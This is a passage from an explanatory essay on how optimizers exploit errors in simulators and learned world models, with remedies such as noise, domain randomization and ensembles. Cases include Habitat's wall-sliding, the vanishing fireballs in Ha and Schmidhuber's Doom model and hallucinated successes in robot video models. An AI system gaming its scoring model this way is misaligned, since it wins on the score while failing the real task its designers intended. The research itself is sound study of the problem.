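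r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here sᵢ is the score of policy i in the simulator, yᵢ is its score on the robot, and s̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies. The coefficient is 1 if the points (sᵢ, yᵢ) lie on a rising straight line and close to 0 if there is no linear relation. It would still be 1 if every policy's simulator score were twice its robot score.

The researchers calculated the coefficient for the success rate and for SPL, a score that also accounts for how direct the route was. They started with essentially the settings of a public 2019 navigation competition, then searched for settings that predicted the real results better. The best combination had sliding turned off.

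| Measure | Competition settings | Sliding turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

At first, the success rate in the simulator predicted little because all but one policy succeeded there almost every time, while real success rates varied widely.

The improved figures are probably somewhat too high, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings, kept the one with the highest correlation and reported its result for the same nine policies. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to their choice of simulator too. But the rise from 0.18 is large, and a known physical fault helps to explain it.

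They changed only the simulator used for evaluation and did not retrain any policy, so the table shows that the simulator's predictions improved, not that the robot navigated better. Their individual results allow a rough check on whether training with sliding mattered. Under the competition settings, the three policies trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.77 in the simulator and 0.61 on the robot, while the other six averaged 0.63 and 0.55. The simulator therefore overrated the policies trained with sliding by about twice as much, as one would expect if they had learned to exploit sliding. Yet these policies did slightly better on the real robot, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that such policies "fail disastrously" there. Both findings are weak evidence about the effect of sliding, because the three policies had also trained without movement noise, while the other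 six had trained with it.

Correlations are higher in papers on newer simulators. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for robots picking up objects, based on a comparison with 752 real trials. *X2Real* (2026) also reports 0.96 for the success rate in general manipulation, but 0.74 across all its tasks. The *X2Real* figures compare one policy's results across different tasks. That policy was not trained on simulated data or selected for its simulator score, so a high correlation is little evidence of how well the simulator would predict a policy optimized against it. Even when scores match, the policy may behave differently in the simulator and on the robot. When putting a spoon into a bowl, it succeeded every time on the robot and 80% of the time in the simulator, but it did the task in different ways.

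### A circuit evolved on a real chip

Testing designs on real hardware avoids a simulator's errors, but selection still fits a design to the conditions of the test. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved electronic circuits directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic and internal connections a computer can reset. Each circuit used 100 cells in a corner of the chip, configured by a string of 1,800 bits, and had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor outside components, and each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones oscillate.

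Each generation had 50 circuits. The computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone in random order and scored it on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The run lasted 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, holding steady at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

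To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and kept each one fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells proved necessary. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing one of them severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Digital designers treat logic gates as outputting only 0 or 1, but the circuit used physical behaviour that this simplification leaves out. A simulator based on the same simplification would have missed those effects, so a model can also be wrong by underrating a design that works.

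However, Lehman and colleagues report that the circuit worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of one particular chip. Every evaluation had taken place on that chip in the same room, so the score did not penalize this dependence. The Khepera's controllers likewise evolved a speed suited to their own sensors and corridor. If a circuit has to work elsewhere, tests on a single chip serve as a model of how other chips will behave, and selection can exploit the differences between that chip and the others.

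### Four kinds of error

The errors in these cases fall into four overlapping groups.

| Kind of error | What the model got wrong | Behaviour that benefited |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical calculation | Euler steps were too long for fast motion | Swimmers twitched small body parts |
| | Very large forces rolled over to zero | Aircraft braked violently |
| Contact and friction | The force that corrected overlaps added energy | Soft robots vibrated across the ground |
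| | The robot slid along walls instead of stopping | Navigation policies cut corners |
| Missing noise | Test inputs never changed | Self-copying programs stopped copying during tests |
| | Food and poison always alternated | Networks ignored what they were eating |
| Missing limits | Atoms could occupy the same point | Carbon atoms collapsed together |

Numerical errors like those from Euler's method are the easiest to reduce, with smaller time steps or a better method of calculation, though this takes more computing time. Contact errors are harder to reduce because materials deform and surfaces switch between sticking and slipping. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators usually replace this behavior with simpler rules, such as contact at single points, to keep the calculation fast. Contact errors affected the four-legged robot of Mouret and colleagues, whose gaits failed partly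 because the simulator handled slipping feet badly. Cheney's soft robots relied on both kinds of error, since the rule for correcting overlaps helped them only when the time step was long enough for them to sink into the ground.

A simulator without noise is more regular than the world, so a policy can come to depend on exact repetition. Jakobi deliberately added noise to address this, but the noise has to resemble real variation. Kadian and colleagues gave the virtual robot random movement errors based on measurements of the real one, and found that the simulator predicted best with the noise set to zero. They concluded that their noise model might not match real conditions.

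Simulators can also omit hardware limits. A robot's motors get weaker as its battery voltage drops, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely include this effect because it depends on load, temperature and the battery's age. A policy can then learn movements that need more force than the real motors can deliver.

*The Distributed Co-Evolution of an On-Board Simulator and Controller* (O'Dowd, Studley and Winfield) gives a different classification, based on which part of the world the simulator gets wrong: the robot's body, its interaction with its surroundings, or the surroundings themselves. The Habitat exploit falls in the second category, and it shows that a simulator can look very realistic and still be easy to exploit. The researchers had scanned the actual room, so the simulated surroundings matched it closely, but the simulator got wrong what happened when the robot touched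 them.

### What the record can show

The anecdotes prove that exploits occur in many kinds of model, but they can't show how often. Researchers submitted them because they were striking, and nobody counted the simulations without exploits. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of stories that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception". That may be true, but a collection chosen this way can't establish it, and they suggest a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised.

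Exploits could also be more common than the published record suggests, because papers usually describe the final, successful experiment and leave out earlier failed runs. Researchers noticed many of these exploits because the behaviour looked absurd or the score was far too good. Few people would report a flaw that made a robot seem 10% faster. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly, but this helps only when the exploit is visible.

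An evolutionary search can find such flaws even in a program that people have used for decades. An evolutionary algorithm playing the Atari game *Q\*bert* found a sequence of moves that kept it on the first level while it collected points almost without limit, which raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The original game's developers had not known about the bug. This was not model exploitation, because the game was the real system and the points were real, but it shows that a search can reach parts of a program that ordinary use does not.

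Most of the searches in the collection were small by current standards, and none used any knowledge of the simulator's code. They could detect a flaw only through its effect on the score, so nothing guided them towards a flaw that only one exact action triggers. The Habitat policies had far more training, but they too could learn only from sensors and rewards. An optimizer that could read the simulator's code might find such a flaw without first having to trigger it by chance. None of these cases tested an optimizer of that kind, so they are weak evidence of how many flaws it would find.

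## What happens when the model is learned

Habitat's users could turn off sliding because it was a rule someone had written. A learned model has no such rule to turn off. It learns from recorded data, and in situations the data hardly cover, its predictions depend on how the network happens to extend the patterns it has fitted. An optimizer searching for high scores can easily end up in those situations.

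### The loop of model-based reinforcement learning

Model-based reinforcement learning usually works in a loop. A robot or game character first acts in the real environment, often at random, while a program records each observation, the action taken and the observation that followed. The program then fits a model to these records by adjusting a network's weights until it predicts the next observation well. An optimizer improves the policy inside the model, where a trial requires only computing time. The robot or character then uses the improved policy to collect new data in the real environment, and the loop repeats.

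The fitting step minimizes the average error over the recorded steps, so each situation counts in proportion to how often it appears in the records. Suppose a model of a car is wrong 1% of the time in ordinary driving and half the time in a skid, and only one recorded step in 1,000 comes from a skid. Its average error is about 1.05%, so it looks accurate. But if skidding earns a high score in the model, the optimizer may settle on a policy that skids half the time, and the model will be wrong on about a quarter of that policy's steps.

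Where data are thin, a model can be wrong in either direction. It might predict that the car recovers from a skid when a real car would crash, or that it crashes when a real car would recover. Optimization favors policies that exploit the first kind of error. Correcting it requires running the overrated policy on a real car, so that the crash enters the data and the next model can predict it. The second kind of error leads the optimizer to avoid skids, so no new data correct it. Repeated rounds of data collection and retraining therefore tend to remove the errors that an optimizer exploits and leave the ones that make it too cautious.

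*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) found an overcautious error in networks that estimate the total future reward for a simulated dog learning to run. The networks had trained on data from a fairly weak policy. When a much better policy controlled the dog, they predicted nearly the same value for every episode and badly underrated the better policy. The paper concluded that the training data lacked the states and actions that lead to high returns.

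Researchers recognized the problem well before neural networks were large enough to model video. In 2011 Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen introduced PILCO, a program that learned control tasks from small amounts of real data. They called the problem model bias, meaning that the learner treats its model as if it were the real system. When data are scarce, many models fit them about equally well but disagree elsewhere, so a planner that uses only one relies on an arbitrary choice. PILCO used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a range, which widens farther from the data. It judged a policy by its average result over the outcomes that were plausible under the model.

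Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, credit PILCO with tasks such as swinging up a pendulum and riding a unicycle, but they write that its uncertainty estimates only partly solve the exploitation problem. One limitation is that these estimates are themselves predictions that depend on assumptions about how smoothly the system behaves. Gaussian processes also become too slow with long histories of images, the kind of data Ha and Schmidhuber wanted to use.

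### Evolving a controller inside an imagined game

Their experiment resembles the older robotics work because they used an evolutionary algorithm, but with a neural network in place of the simulator. The task came from VizDoom, a research version of the video game *Doom*. The player moves left or right at one end of a room while monsters at the other end shoot fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about 60 seconds). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 consecutive games is above 750.

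Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. These players survived about 210 steps on average, so the recordings contained roughly two million frames, and very few came from late in a long game. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, which carries a memory from step to step, learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers from the current ones and the player's action. It also predicted whether the player was about to die.

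After training, the second network could run without the real game and produce an imagined one for a controller to play. The program fed each prediction back in as the next observation and ended the imagined game whenever the predicted chance of death went above 50%. The two networks had about 6.1 million adjustable weights between them, while the controller had only 1,088 and chose its moves from a single weighted sum. An algorithm called CMA-ES evolved the controller's weights using only imagined games. Each generation had 64 controllers, and each controller's score was its average survival time over 16 games.

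In early runs, evolution found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting in some imagined games. If a fireball began to form, the player could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. No movement does this in the real game. The score measured survival, which was what the researchers wanted to measure, so the fault lay in the model.

Ha and Schmidhuber explain that policies like this usually reach states far from the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. They also point to the controller's inputs, which included the predictor's entire memory as well as the 64 numbers that described the current frame. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state. The fireballs existed only in the predictor's memory, so evolution could select for movements that changed that memory directly. None of the hand-built simulators in the earlier cases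 exposed so much to a controller. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

Ha and Schmidhuber suspected that this weakness was why many earlier researchers had learned models of games without using them to replace the games. In their car-racing experiment, they too kept the actual game. The controller evolved in it and used the model only for extra inputs, so errors in the model could not inflate its score. The controller averaged 906 points, enough to solve the task.

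### Making the imagined game less predictable

Ha and Schmidhuber made the Doom model more random so that it would be harder to exploit. The predictor produced a probability distribution built from several bell curves, and the program drew the next state from it. Separate curves can represent separate events, such as a monster shooting or holding its fire. Raising a setting called the temperature, τ, makes the program draw more often from the less likely curves and widens each curve. The program applies the temperature by raising the odds between any two curves to the power 1/τ.

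Suppose the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 against a monster shooting at some moment. At a temperature of 1, the program uses those odds unchanged. At 0.5 they become 81 to 1, and at 0.1 they become 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to 1, so the monster effectively never shoots. At 1.15 they fall to about 6.8 to 1, so fireballs are somewhat more common than the model predicts.

Ha and Schmidhuber evolved controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games. The ± figures are standard deviations.

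| Temperature | Survival in the learned model | Survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement | – | 210 ± 108 |

The first row has the largest gap but is not the clearest case of exploitation, because at that temperature the monsters failed to shoot whatever the player did. Nearly every controller would have got an almost perfect score, so evolution had little basis for choosing between them and returned one no better than random movement. A model that gives all policies the same score reverses no rankings, which is why the theorem of Bhamidipaty and colleagues makes an exception for it, but it is useless for training.

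At a temperature of 1, the controller scored 277 steps higher in the model's imagined game than in the real game, though it still solved the real one. At 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, so the controller scored higher in the real game. At 1.30, the imagined game was so hard that the controller learned less from it, though it played more consistently.

The improvement from 868 to 1,092 is about three standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance in the test games. But each row appears to describe a single evolved controller, and repeating the evolution might give different figures. The researchers also needed the real game to choose the temperature, because scores in the model were highest at the two settings that failed.

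Extra randomness can help by bringing back events that the model had made too rare and by disrupting tricks that depend on a precise sequence of predicted states. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the temperature as a trade-off between realism and exploitability. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a conference version of the same work, adds that agents that do well at higher temperatures generally also do better at the normal setting.

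They ran the data-collection loop only once. Random movement provided enough data in a game where fireballs arrive within the first few seconds, but they expected harder tasks to need repeated rounds, because a player may have to learn some skills before it can reach most of the environment. They also suggested rewarding the controller for reaching situations that the model predicts badly, so that it would collect data where the model most needs improvement.

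### Video models for ranking and training robots

Many recent world models for robots are video generators. The model takes the latest camera images and the robot's intended movements and generates the next few frames. The policy reacts to those frames as if they came from the robot's cameras, and the process repeats. Researchers use these models to estimate which of several policies works best without having to run them on a real robot, and sometimes to train a policy further.

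Most of the available data come from people demonstrating tasks by remote control, and people usually succeed. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that a model fitted to such data often generated a success even when the policy's actions should have led to a failure. This "hallucinated success" was the most common fault in its comparison models. A model that has seen hardly any failures mostly overestimates how well a policy will do, whereas random gaps in the data might cause errors in either direction. Overestimates are the more dangerous error if an optimizer is going to use the model.

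To record more failures, Yin and colleagues let a robot arm play with objects for 30 hours, partly overnight and unattended. One AI model generated small tasks based on what was on the table, such as pushing an object forward, and another controlled the arm as it attempted them. The researchers had considered sending the robot wherever the world model was most uncertain, which is close to Ha and Schmidhuber's suggestion. They found that hard to make reliable because the uncertainty estimates were unstable and shifted each time the world model was updated with new data. Changing the instructions gave them enough variety without that problem.

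They then compared a model fitted to six hours of play with one fitted to six hours of demonstrations, using more than 500 clips from over 20 policies. They scored each model by how much its video differed visually from the real video, so lower is better. The play and demonstration models were almost equal on successful actions (0.082 and 0.084), but the play model did better on missed grasps (0.066 against 0.080) and slipping objects (0.078 against 0.090). With the same amount of data, accuracy therefore depended on what the robot had done while recording.

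For the ranking test, Yin and colleagues built 18 policies that varied widely in quality and ran each one 20 times on the robot and 50 times in the model. The correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.88. That is a good result, especially since 20 real trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate, with a typical error of about 11 percentage points for a policy that works half the time. But all 18 policies had learned from human demonstrations and none had trained inside the model, so, as with *X2Real*, the correlation does not show how well the model would predict the success rate of a policy optimized against it.

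A third model, fitted to recordings of people moving the objects about freely, predicted the success rates least accurately and often produced blurry video. Yin and colleagues suggest that its data were diverse but did not resemble what the policies did.

They also trained policies inside the model, on tasks such as taking a carrot out of a bowl and folding a towel. Each policy started from at most ten demonstrations. It generated actions by refining random noise, and reinforcement learning changed only how it chose the noise, which kept its behaviour fairly close to the original policy's. Yin and colleagues report that real success rates rose by up to 65%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because they tested each version in only 20 real trials. They also describe the figure in one place as a gain over the original policy and in another as a comparison with training in the demonstration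 model. When the policy was trained in the demonstration model, it began to exploit wrongly predicted successes, and its real success rate fell.

A policy that exploits its model does not always fail in reality. In these runs, several policies trained in the comparison models partly collapsed into actions that earned high scores in the model but made no sense in reality. These policies often still worked well on the robot. Yin and colleagues suspect that they had also learned something useful, and that the situations that triggered the senseless actions never came up in reality.

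Long training was more damaging. A policy could keep improving in the model while getting worse on the robot, particularly if it repeatedly returned to a small set of high-scoring states. This resembles the calculation with the rare physics bug, where more search first improved the real result and then ruined it. These remarks are based on a handful of runs, not a controlled experiment, so they do not show how much training is too much.

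### Plausible video and faithful prediction

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what makes a video model reliable for evaluating robot policies. The study drew on entries from more than 100 teams in a public competition and sampled 324,000 generated segments. Each episode consists of 20 to 30 segments, so the sample amounts to about 11,000 to 16,000 episodes. Human annotators compared each episode with a real reference run and scored it from 0 to 3. Only episodes that ended with the same success or failure as the real run could score a 2 or a 3.

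Some common measures of video quality were negatively correlated with the human scores. The correlation was −0.45 for a measure of how steady the background looked and −0.42 for a measure of stable surface texture. A model can do very well on both by producing a still picture that ignores the robot's actions. If it does that for every policy, it will predict the same outcome for a good one and a bad one.

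Hand-built simulators seldom ignore the robot's actions, because the motor command appears in their equations. In a video network, researchers have to find a way to make the actions affect the generated video. Ma and colleagues scored how closely the generated robot arm followed the real arm's path, with higher scores being better. A model that received no actions scored 0.158. Feeding the actions in through cross-attention, a standard way of connecting a network to an extra input, raised the score only to 0.162. Drawing the intended movements as images and combining them with the video data from the start raised it to 0.353.

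Errors also built up over time. Ma and colleagues had several models generate 40 seconds of video and compared the frames with the real recording. For the worst model, Stable Video Diffusion, the squared error per pixel was about five times as large in the last eight seconds as in the first eight. A model with a memory of earlier frames, including a permanent copy of the first one, was much more accurate throughout, but it also got worse. Its score on a measure of how far generated motion differs from real motion rose from 35 to 98.

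Visual drift matters only when it changes the outcome, such as whether the gripper is holding the object. A small error in the position of a background shelf may never change the outcome, but an error of a few millimetres at the fingertips can turn a missed grasp into a success. These measurements therefore show how inaccurate the models are, but not how far an optimizer could exploit them.

### Where optimizing inside a learned model works

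Some of the best-known results in reinforcement learning come from systems that optimize against learned models. MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2020, learned models of Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari games, and planned with them to reach superhuman strength in the board games. Its model predicted only what the planner needed, such as rewards and the value of a position, without reproducing the screen or the board. MuZero also kept playing new games with its latest policy and learning from them. If the model overrated a line of play, MuZero would tend to choose it and lose, and the lost game would become training data.

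Dreamer 4 (2025) learned a video model of the game *Minecraft* from recordings of human players, then trained a policy inside that model without practising in the real game. The policy could then obtain diamonds in the real game, which takes a long chain of steps. This is strong evidence that a learned model does not always need fresh data from the policy being trained. But the policy had first learned to imitate the human players, so it began in situations that the recordings covered, and its later training discouraged it from straying far from that behaviour.

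Spieler and Behnke tested directly whether their planner exploited its learned model. The planner takes a few action sequences suggested by a policy and adjusts each one in the direction that raises the predicted return fastest. They compared predicted with actual returns over 30 episodes on a simulated acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upright. The differences were small, and they concluded that the planner may not be exploiting the model. They thought this was probably because it planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step, which let it correct for wrong predictions.

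The amount of search may also matter. The planner considered five sequences of 15 steps and adjusted each once, so it used 75 model predictions per decision. Two earlier planners in the same comparison used 120,000. The planner is unlikely to find a rare model error by trying only five sequences close to the policy's suggestion, and Spieler and Behnke suggest that staying near the policy keeps it away from unfamiliar states. In their tests on other tasks, longer horizons and more rounds of adjustment sometimes worsened real performance, possibly because of model errors.

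The acrobot result covers a single task, and Spieler and Behnke warn that models of other environments may be less accurate. Their planner also averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000 points on this task, so the result provides little evidence about what happens when an optimizer approaches the maximum score.

Fresh data, short horizons and narrow domains each explain some of these successes, but none explains them all. Dreamer 4 had no fresh data, and *Minecraft* is not a narrow domain in the way that chess is. A feature that fits these cases better is that the optimizer mostly stayed where the model had data. MuZero kept collecting new data as its policy changed. Dreamer 4, the acrobot planner and the robot policies that Yin and colleagues improved stayed close to behaviour that the data already covered. In the Doom experiment, nothing kept evolution near the random movements in the recordings,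 and nobody collected more data after it moved away from them.

This explanation fits a small number of cases, and neither the published successes nor the anecdotes about exploits are a random sample. Most of these systems also benefited from learning in games or simulations, where MuZero, for example, could lose as many games as it took to correct its model.

### Errors in weights and errors in code

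A hand-written simulator is usually wrong because of a particular rule, such as the Euler step or the force that separates overlapping bodies. The error appears wherever that rule applies, but the rest of the physics can remain accurate far outside tested conditions. An equation for momentum, for example, works at speeds that no robot in the laboratory has reached. A learned model's accuracy in a region, however, depends on data from in or near that region, and its errors are spread through all the places where data are thin.

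However, learned models can improve without anyone having to understand the fault. Cloth and soft objects are hard to describe with equations, but a video model can learn about them from recordings. When Yin and colleagues increased their play data from six hours to 30, predictions improved for five of the six kinds of event they measured. The visual error fell from 0.099 to 0.094 for deforming objects such as towels, but rose slightly for collisions, from 0.074 to 0.076.

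More training data can also make a model worse in some respects. When Ma and colleagues added recordings of other robots to a model's training set, its average score over several measures rose from 0.565 to 0.594, but its accuracy in following the arm's path fell from 0.257 to 0.148, probably because the other robots moved differently. A programmer who patches one collision rule can usually work out what else the patch affects. That is harder after retraining, which changes all the weights at once, so a model that has improved on average may have become worse at what a policy depends on.

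Researchers also can't find an exploit by reading the weights, the way a programmer might find Feldt's overflow by reading the code. They usually have to infer from behaviour where a learned model is unreliable, for instance by training an ensemble and checking where its members disagree. Watching the video can reveal an exploit when objects duplicate or disappear, but a hallucinated success can look like a real one.

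An optimizer, however, can use the weights even if no one understands them. Because a neural network is differentiable, a program can calculate how a small change to each action would alter the predicted return, whether or not the prediction is correct. Errors in a learned model also often vary more smoothly than a sharp bug in a simulator, which makes them easier to find by following the gradient. Spieler and Behnke's planner used these gradients and showed little sign of exploitation, but it took only one gradient step before each action, so the experiment leaves open what a planner taking thousands of steps would find.

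## Randomizing the details a model gets wrong

A designer who can't remove a model's errors can vary them randomly from one trial to the next. Behaviour that depends on a particular error then scores well in some trials and badly in others, so a search that averages over trials will tend to drop it. The method grew out of experiments in which evolutionary roboticists added random noise to their simulators.

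### Three levels of noise

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much noise a simulator needs. They measured the sensors and motors of a real Khepera robot and fitted equations to the results, so their simulator was far more detailed than the 300-line program Jakobi wrote later. They used it to evolve small neural networks for two tasks. In one, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50-centimetre-square arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. In the other, it had to reach a desk lamp.

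For each task, the researchers ran evolution five times without noise, five times with noise at about the level they had measured, and five times with twice that much. They then loaded the 30 resulting controllers onto the real robot and scored each out of 10 for how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

| Noise in the simulator | Average match, avoiding obstacles | Average match, finding the lamp |
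|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Without noise, the simulated robot reacted the same way every time it met the same situation. One controller turned exactly 90 degrees at each wall, which took it round the room indefinitely and earned a good score. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it couldn't settle into this circuit. Because its network was also blind on one side, it ended up hitting things.

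Too much noise failed because the extra noise was itself an error in the simulator, and evolution exploited it. One light-seeking controller used a light sensor on each side to drive the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received slightly too little light to start the wheels. In the simulator with doubled noise, random fluctuations sometimes pushed both readings over the threshold at once, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors fluctuated too little for this, so the real robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and occasionally backed into the rear wall. It got 2 out of 10, the lowest mark of all.

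The figures are weaker evidence than these two cases. Jakobi and colleagues assigned the marks by their own judgment, and no difference between two noise levels on a single task would pass a standard significance test. They had also hoped extra noise would blur the simulator's remaining errors, but called the support for this inconclusive. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, drew on this study and an earlier one for the advice that too much noise is better than too little. The marks hardly support that advice, since doubled noise did slightly better than no noise on one task and slightly worse on the other.

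### Changing the simulator between trials

By 1997 Jakobi had an explanation for the failures with doubled noise. The noise was present in every trial, so a controller could rely on it. To make a detail unreliable, a designer has to vary it between trials and score each controller over several trials. Noise within a trial is still needed because real sensors are noisy, but its level should also vary between trials.

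Jakobi turned this into a procedure for building what he called minimal simulations. The designer first chooses and models a few real interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are enough for the task. For the T-maze, where the robot had to remember which side a lamp had been on, he chose three: how the robot moves when its motors turn, how the infrared sensors respond to a straight corridor wall, and how the light sensors respond to a lamp.

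A working program contains much more than that. It needs a corridor length, for instance, even though the controller shouldn't depend on it. It may also contain deliberate shortcuts, such as the continuous wall where the real maze has an opening. The designer lists all these details and varies them so widely between trials that a controller can score well every time only by ignoring them.

The chosen interactions also vary, but only slightly. They vary because the model of them is inaccurate, and a controller that works with a range of slightly different sensors and motors is more likely to work with the real ones. If the range is too wide, nothing evolves. Jakobi suggested setting it from the designer's estimate of the inaccuracy.

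He argued that a controller that scores reliably in such a simulator should work on the robot, however crude the simulator is. A cruder simulator needs more variation, and with too much variation no controller can score reliably. That failure is much safer than ordinary model exploitation because the designer sees it in the simulator, before the controller is on a robot. The method only protects against errors in the details that the designer varied enough.

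### When a shortcut stops paying

Suppose one controller in the T-maze ignores the wall behind the robot and always scores 80. Another steers by that wall, scoring 100 if the wall gives strong readings and 30 if it doesn't. The program picks one of three kinds of reading at random for each trial, much as Jakobi's did.

| Readings from the back wall | Careful controller | Controller that uses the wall |
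|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 100 |
| Weak | 80 | 30 |
| Random | 80 | 30 |
| Average | 80 | 53 |

If the simulator always gave strong readings, evolution would choose the shortcut. Across the three versions it chooses the careful controller. In general, let p be the share of trials in which the shortcut works, g what it gains when it works and l what it loses when it fails. The shortcut has the higher average score if

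p > l / (g + l)

In the table g is 20 and l is 50, so the shortcut would have to work in more than 71% of trials to win. If it lost only 5 points when it failed, it would win whenever it worked in more than 20% of trials, and the variation in the table would not remove it. The damage on the robot might then be small, if failure there is no worse than failure in the simulator.

A single trial isn't enough to show the difference, because the shortcut beats the careful controller one time in three. That chance falls to 11% with two trials and to about 0.3% with ten. Jakobi used ten trials in the maze, and his program rescored parents whenever they bred, so a controller could not keep a lucky score for long.

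If a controller with a memory can work out early in a trial which version it is in, it can use the wall when the readings are strong and drive carefully otherwise, for an average of 87. Randomization favours this controller over the one that always ignores the wall. The controller would transfer well if the real maze triggered its careful behaviour, and badly if something there resembled the version in which the shortcut works.

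### Three robots

In the maze simulator, Jakobi varied the width of the corridors from 13 to 23 centimetres and started the robot up to 22.5 degrees off course. He also varied the length of the first corridor and of its lit stretch, the sensors' response to distance, and a steering bias that made the robot curve when it should have gone straight. Reliable controllers evolved in about 1,000 generations, which took four hours of computing. The same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months.

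He tested one of these controllers in 60 consecutive trials on the real Khepera, and it turned the correct way every time. A third of the trials took place in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulator, so the controller also worked outside the range it had trained on.

The second robot was a camera hanging from a gantry, a frame that moved it around a small black arena like a wheeled vehicle. It had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square on the same wall. Researchers had already evolved controllers for this task on the hardware in about 36 hours. These succeeded about 80% of the time, but only under certain lighting, and opening the laboratory blinds could make them fail. When the researchers then hung lamps that flashed at different rates, the controllers failed completely.

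Jakobi evolved new controllers for the flashing lights without simulating the lights. Each pixel of the camera image was a number from 0 to 15. On the real robot, a pixel aimed at a white shape almost always read 14 or 15, and a pixel aimed at the black wall read 13 or less. He treated only these ranges as dependable. In simulation, the values within a range changed at random over time in some trials, changed as the robot turned in others, and stayed constant in others. Pixels aimed at the floor or ceiling could take any value. He also shifted the corners of the shapes by up to 5 centimetres, because the real camera looked into a slightly warped mirror.

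The controller Jakobi tested succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials under the flashing lights. One of the five failures happened when his body blocked the lamps while he was polishing the gantry's rails. He needed a more capable search to get this result. He had started with the networks and genetic algorithm from the hardware experiment, and they produced nothing reliable in run after run.

Both results are impressive for such simple simulators, but Jakobi reported real-world trials of only one controller per robot and no comparison with the same simulators without variation. The experiments therefore show that the whole procedure can work, but not how much randomizing contributed.

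A third robot shows why that matters. In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), Jakobi evolved a controller for a robot with eight legs and 16 motors. It had to walk, turn away from objects it sensed and back away from objects it hit. Evolution took about 3,500 generations and 14 hours of computing, and would have taken more than 11 weeks on the robot. Predicting what 16 motors will do when legs pull against each other is very difficult, and Jakobi didn't try. His program added up the movement of the legs on each side and gave more weight to legs closer to the ground. This is physically wrong, since a leg in the air can't push a robot forward. But to score well, a controller had to press down the legs that were moving the right way and lift the others, as a real walking robot does. Controllers lost points for dragging the robot's belly or losing balance.

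The simulator was therefore accurate enough for good walking and badly wrong about much else, but controllers gained no fitness from the wrong predictions. This walking robot is poor evidence for the noise method, though Mouret and colleagues count it among the method's successes, because Jakobi found "no need to vary the simulation at all". He says that the evolved controllers worked on the robot but not how many trials he ran.

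### Domain randomization and ensembles

Reinforcement learning later adopted the same idea under the name domain randomization. The optimizer looks for the policy π with the highest

average of J(π, v) over versions v of the simulator

where J is the expected return and each v has its own randomly chosen friction, masses, lighting or delays. Josh Tobin and colleagues introduced the name in 2017, when they trained a network to locate objects using simulated images with random colours, textures and lighting. OpenAI then randomized physical properties as well to train a robot hand, which turned a block in its fingers and later a Rubik's Cube.

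*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as widely adopted, and Aljalbout and colleagues list it in their survey among the techniques behind recent successes. They advise engineers to make the simulator as accurate as they can for the task and then train policies that can cope with the remaining gap, whereas Jakobi was willing to keep a crude model and compensate with variation.

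A learned model has no friction setting to vary, but researchers can train an ensemble, which is several networks fitted to the same task from different random starting weights. Their predictions agree where data are plentiful and tend to differ where data are scarce. If one network predicts a false reward, the others often won't, so an optimizer that has to do well across all the networks gains less by pursuing that reward.

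Thanard Kurutach and colleagues trained policies this way in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018). At each step of a rollout, a randomly chosen network predicted what happened next, and training stopped once the policy no longer improved in most of the networks. Kurtland Chua and colleagues used an ensemble for planning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). Their planner scored each sequence of actions by its average return over rollouts through different networks. Other methods also subtract a penalty where the networks disagree. The temperature setting in Ha and Schmidhuber's imagined *Doom* game is closer to the noise experiments of 1995, because it stayed the same throughout training.

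### Choosing what to vary

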